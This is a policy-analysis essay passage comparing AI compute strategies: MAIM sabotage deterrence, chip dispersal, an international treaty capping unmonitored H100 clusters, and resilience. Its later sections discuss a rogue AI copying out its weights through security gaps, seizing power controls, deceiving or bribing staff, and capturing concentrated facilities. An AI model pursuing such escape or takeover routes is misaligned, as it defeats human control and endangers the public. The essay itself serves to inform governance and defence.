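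A state would start with spying and covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and finally wider hostilities, giving the other side several chances to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to build large AI data centers away from cities, leave them unfortified, and let rivals monitor them, to keep this escalation from turning into a general war. The proposal assumes that frontier AI will continue to need large campuses that foreign governments can find and damage.

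### Three claims and their odds

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* divides the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is to hold. It treats the United States as the leader and China as the rival, but Delaney thinks the same reasoning applies if they swap places or if Russia replaces China.

The argument starts from the claim that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. Once AI systems can do AI research by themselves, a lead of a few months might grow into an overwhelming one. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), doubts that even this would overturn nuclear deterrence. A disarming strike would be extremely complicated and impossible to rehearse in reality, and the defender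 could use decoys and keep its systems off networks. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China might also keep up by stealing the model. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe, so a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could still lead them to attack. Delaney puts the probability that China would expect to lose nearly all its power at about 70 percent.

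If China did expect this, it would also have to be willing to act. Delaney puts this claim at 60 percent, counting it as true only if Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months. China would have a reason to act because no American promise of restraint would bind the United States once it had overwhelming power. But China would risk terrible retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would also struggle to decide when to act, because AI improves gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at a large fleet of AIs designing the next generation without human involvement. They also think a vague line can deter, since nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack even though the United States has never specified exactly how it would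 respond.

The remaining claim is that the United States would slow down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives this 60 percent as well. Multiplying the three gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25,

or a one-in-four chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. These are one researcher's judgments, and small changes add up: at 80 percent for each claim, the result would be about 50 percent. The claim that the United States would give way depends most on where the chips are. A government that could continue training after an attack would have much less reason to back down.

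### Would a threatened state scatter its chips?

Wildeford and Delaney think a state might be able to protect its AI project from sabotage. It could hide the project underground, fortify it, divide it among several places, or move it after losing a site. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works only while AI projects stay vulnerable, but the threat of sabotage gives every state with an AI project a reason to make its own less vulnerable. Delaney therefore suggests that anyone who wants the United States to win the race should favor fortified data centers and investment in distributed training.

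A comment defending MAIM, posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article, concedes that fortifying, dispersing and concealing compute would all appeal to a state that wanted to escape the threat. But it argues that states could agree to keep their compute centralized if they preferred the stability of being vulnerable to each other. A state could also threaten to attack a rival's large underground data center during construction.

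Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that their owners can't easily put them underground. Protecting the buildings would take time and money away from the race. A state that fortified its sites while refusing inspections would also confirm its rivals' suspicions, and they could then justify stronger measures.

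These replies are more convincing about hiding a frontier training run than about dividing one. Training over the internet is still far too slow to reach the frontier, so a state can't yet replace its campuses with thousands of small machines. But it could link ten campuses with fiber-optic cable. Satellites would detect all ten, but an attacker who wanted to stop the project would need to hit most of them, and that many strikes on another nuclear power's territory could hardly be seen as a limited warning.

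The victim could also replace what it lost. Suppose an attack destroys 90 percent of a country's AI compute, and the country goes on adding new chips at the pace that would have multiplied its original stock by 2.6 in a year. It regains its original level after t years, when

0.1 + (2.6^t − 1) = 1,

so t is about 0.67, or eight months. After two years it has 87 percent of the compute it would have had without the attack. This is optimistic, because the country would have to rebuild data centers as well as buy chips, and investors might hesitate to pay for new targets. An attack that also interrupted chip production would have longer effects. Still, the calculation shows why a single round of strikes would be unlikely to stop a determined state for long.

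MIRI's essay reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. A project can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In strategy exercises about superintelligence, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides continued more slowly. David Abecassis, who wrote the essay, had never seen sabotage halt AI development in such a game, though he says he has seen only a limited number of them.

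If sabotage only delays a project, a state that expects to dominate the world may accept the delay. Rivals would then have to deter it by threatening things it values besides AI, which is much more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM only needs to prevent superintelligence for some years, until states have agreed on inspections they can trust. They add that the cost of protecting a project would slow it down even if no attack took place.

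MAIM also makes it harder to decide how secure AI companies should be. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* observes that MAIM needs security strong enough to keep models away from criminals and terrorists, but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage each other's projects. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should therefore oppose the highest level of cybersecurity. Weaknesses that let foreign spies into a data center could also help a rogue AI, because someone, or the AI itself, might use them to copy the weights out.

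### Gathering the chips under inspection

Abecassis would rather draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at the assembly of enough of them for frontier training. Rivals can observe either much more easily than they can judge how close a foreign laboratory is to superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has since set out a draft treaty along these lines, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of more powerful general AI, possibly for decades.

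The coalition would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect companies and universities but hardly any households. The coalition would also ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and supervision, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations.

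The two kinds of limit are reasonably consistent. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and training runs typically achieve perhaps 40 percent of a chip's maximum. At that rate, an owner with 16 chips would need 18 days to reach 10^22 operations, enough to break the rules on supervised training, and about five years to reach the upper limit of 10^24.

Police and intelligence agencies would search for existing chips using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Owners would have to bring larger groups of chips under monitoring. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the facilities and check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices built into the chips might later do some of this work. Manufacturers would have to account for every new chip.

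Scher and colleagues argue that old chips should be tracked down even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They don't think voluntary registration would be enough, because the United States and China would each suspect the other of holding chips back.

The treaty would leave many possible hosts for a rogue AI in private hands. An eight-chip H100 server, which can run a trillion-parameter model, counts as 8 H100e, so anyone could legally keep two of them together. The 47,500 small-site servers in the earlier example would all be within the limit if each were in a separate building. Newer hardware would exceed the limit more often, since a server with eight B200 chips counts as about 18 H100e. The hardware for a model five times larger would also exceed it, since that model needs three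 eight-chip servers with 141 GB per chip, or 24 H100e.

Scher and colleagues designed the limit to prevent the training of a dangerous AI, not to catch one that has escaped. They write that governments must stop before an AI exists that can do catastrophic harm simply by running, because controlling it would require much more intrusive measures. Collecting the larger clusters would still help against an escaped AI, because it would have fewer machines to rent or steal and inspectors would be more likely to notice it on the collected ones.

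Better software would gradually weaken the limit. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. To compensate, the coalition would have to lower its limit from 16 H100e to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and less than a single H100 after three. By then it would be trying to regulate gaming computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and possibly unworkable. They therefore want to ban research that makes general AI more capable, including research into more efficient training. The chip limit would not last without this ban, which is far more intrusive than moving servers into registered buildings.

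### Services that have to survive an attack

Hospitals that use AI to read scans and banks that use it to detect fraud want it to work during a war. Amazon's customers in the Gulf moved their services abroad after the Iranian strikes, and Yandex is spreading its cloud over more locations after the Ukrainian strikes. Both responses make services harder to destroy, and neither company's customers would welcome a rule that put all those services back in a few buildings.

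Armed forces have an even stronger reason to avoid depending on a few distant sites. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that centralized AI works well while communications are reliable but loses much of its value when they fail and soldiers have to decide quickly. The article recommends that the United States build networks of locally controlled systems that allies can use together, and contrasts this approach with China's preference for central control.

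Military users would also object to inspectors. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe note that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspecting one means inspecting the other. An inspector who could tell what a chip was doing might learn a state's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" that sets standards, such as separate hardware or watermarks, to make military systems recognizable. Monitoring might then be easier to accept, but the military's own chips would still go unmonitored unless states agreed to open those sites too.

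Frelinger and Mueller (2026), researchers at RAND, make a broader case for resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to prepare for whatever course the development of human-level AI takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. They would make the AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy is inspired by developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. A nuclear force that can ride out an attack can still respond afterward, so its owner doesn't have to fire first in a crisis. Likewise, if a country's AI systems can survive an attack, its rivals have less to gain from attacking them.

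In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr also prefers resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurances, to threats of preventive war. RAND's strategists want attacks to accomplish little. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, in which states keep the peace by leaving their AI projects open to attack.

The two sides are partly talking about different hardware. MAIM concerns the huge sites that train frontier models, while a hospital needs only enough compute to run a finished model. The chips for an eight-chip server would cost roughly $250,000 at 2025 prices, and the server would use about 10 kilowatts, which a backup generator can supply. Scher and colleagues' treaty would allow such a server. A government could therefore keep frontier training on a few visible campuses and still encourage hospitals and banks to run their own models.

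That compromise would give a rogue AI more places to run. If 20,000 hospitals and banks each bought a server, 20,000 more machines could each host a trillion-parameter model, many of them in organizations with little expertise in computer security. But each server would have a known owner who could unplug it, so together they would be less dangerous than the same number of servers with no known owner, if someone could tell the owners which machines were infected.

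### Comparing the policies

One owner can switch off many sites that an enemy would have to hit one by one. Another possible policy is therefore to spread the chips over many sites, but register them and give the authorities a reliable way to shut them down. IFP, an American think tank, combines some of these elements. It recommends building a data center whose activities outsiders could fully verify, developing ways for intelligence agencies to monitor compute without other countries' help, and investing in resilience.

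The entries below are judgments based on the arguments so far, since no country has tried any of these policies in full.

| Policy | Shutting down a rogue AI | An enemy's ability to disable lawful services | Power of whoever controls the sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep frontier training on large, exposed campuses (MAIM) | Easier before the weights escape, little help afterwards | High for services that share those campuses | Remains with today's owners, though rival states can threaten them |
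| Gather most chips in monitored facilities | Easier, though small servers remain outside | High if there are few facilities, lower if there are many | Very great for the governments in charge |
| Disperse and fortify sites without central control | Hard, because each owner has to act | Low | Divided among many owners |
| Disperse sites but register them and fit shutdown controls | Easier if the controls work | Low against missiles, high if an enemy takes over the controls | Great for whoever operates the controls |

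An enemy who captured a common shutdown system could stop every site at once. Governments could reduce this risk by requiring several people or countries to approve a shutdown order, or by giving each region its own controls. Either measure would slow the response to a rogue AI.

Concentration also gives some people power over others. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse a system that centralizes AI hardware, monitors training and tracks researchers. They suggest international control, narrow legal powers and openness as safeguards. They also argue that the present course is worse, because it might leave one to ten people in control of a private company's superintelligence. That comparison assumes that superintelligence can be built and controlled, so the case for giving governments such a large new power is weaker for anyone who doubts either.

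A government that hosts monitored facilities could also expel the inspectors and use the chips to race for superintelligence. It might need little time, because the treaty leaves the chips intact so that people can keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this to make the treaty more acceptable, and rely instead on inspection and the threat of enforcement.

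### If people lose access to the sites

Concentrated chips are easy to shut down only while people still control access to the buildings, the power supply and the staff. If an AI had taken over power controls, as in RAND's *Robot Insurgency* exercise, officials might be unable to disconnect a campus from the grid because the AI would be operating the switches. The AI might also deceive or bribe the staff, or persuade a government to protect it.

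Concentrating the chips would then make the situation worse. The five largest AI sites hold perhaps an eighth of the world's running compute, so if an AI seized all five, the rest of the world would still have most of the chips. If a treaty had moved nearly all large clusters into monitored facilities, an AI that controlled those facilities would have almost all the compute, including the hardware to train a successor. Its opponents would have only small servers and gaming computers.

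On-site inspectors offer some protection because they can notice a false report and pull a cable without relying on a network that the AI may have compromised. Capturing every facility would also be harder for an AI if the facilities were divided among countries and each had its own staff, power and software. Governments could still attack a campus after losing control of it, because it can't move, as long as they controlled their own weapons and the AI had not already sent its weights elsewhere.
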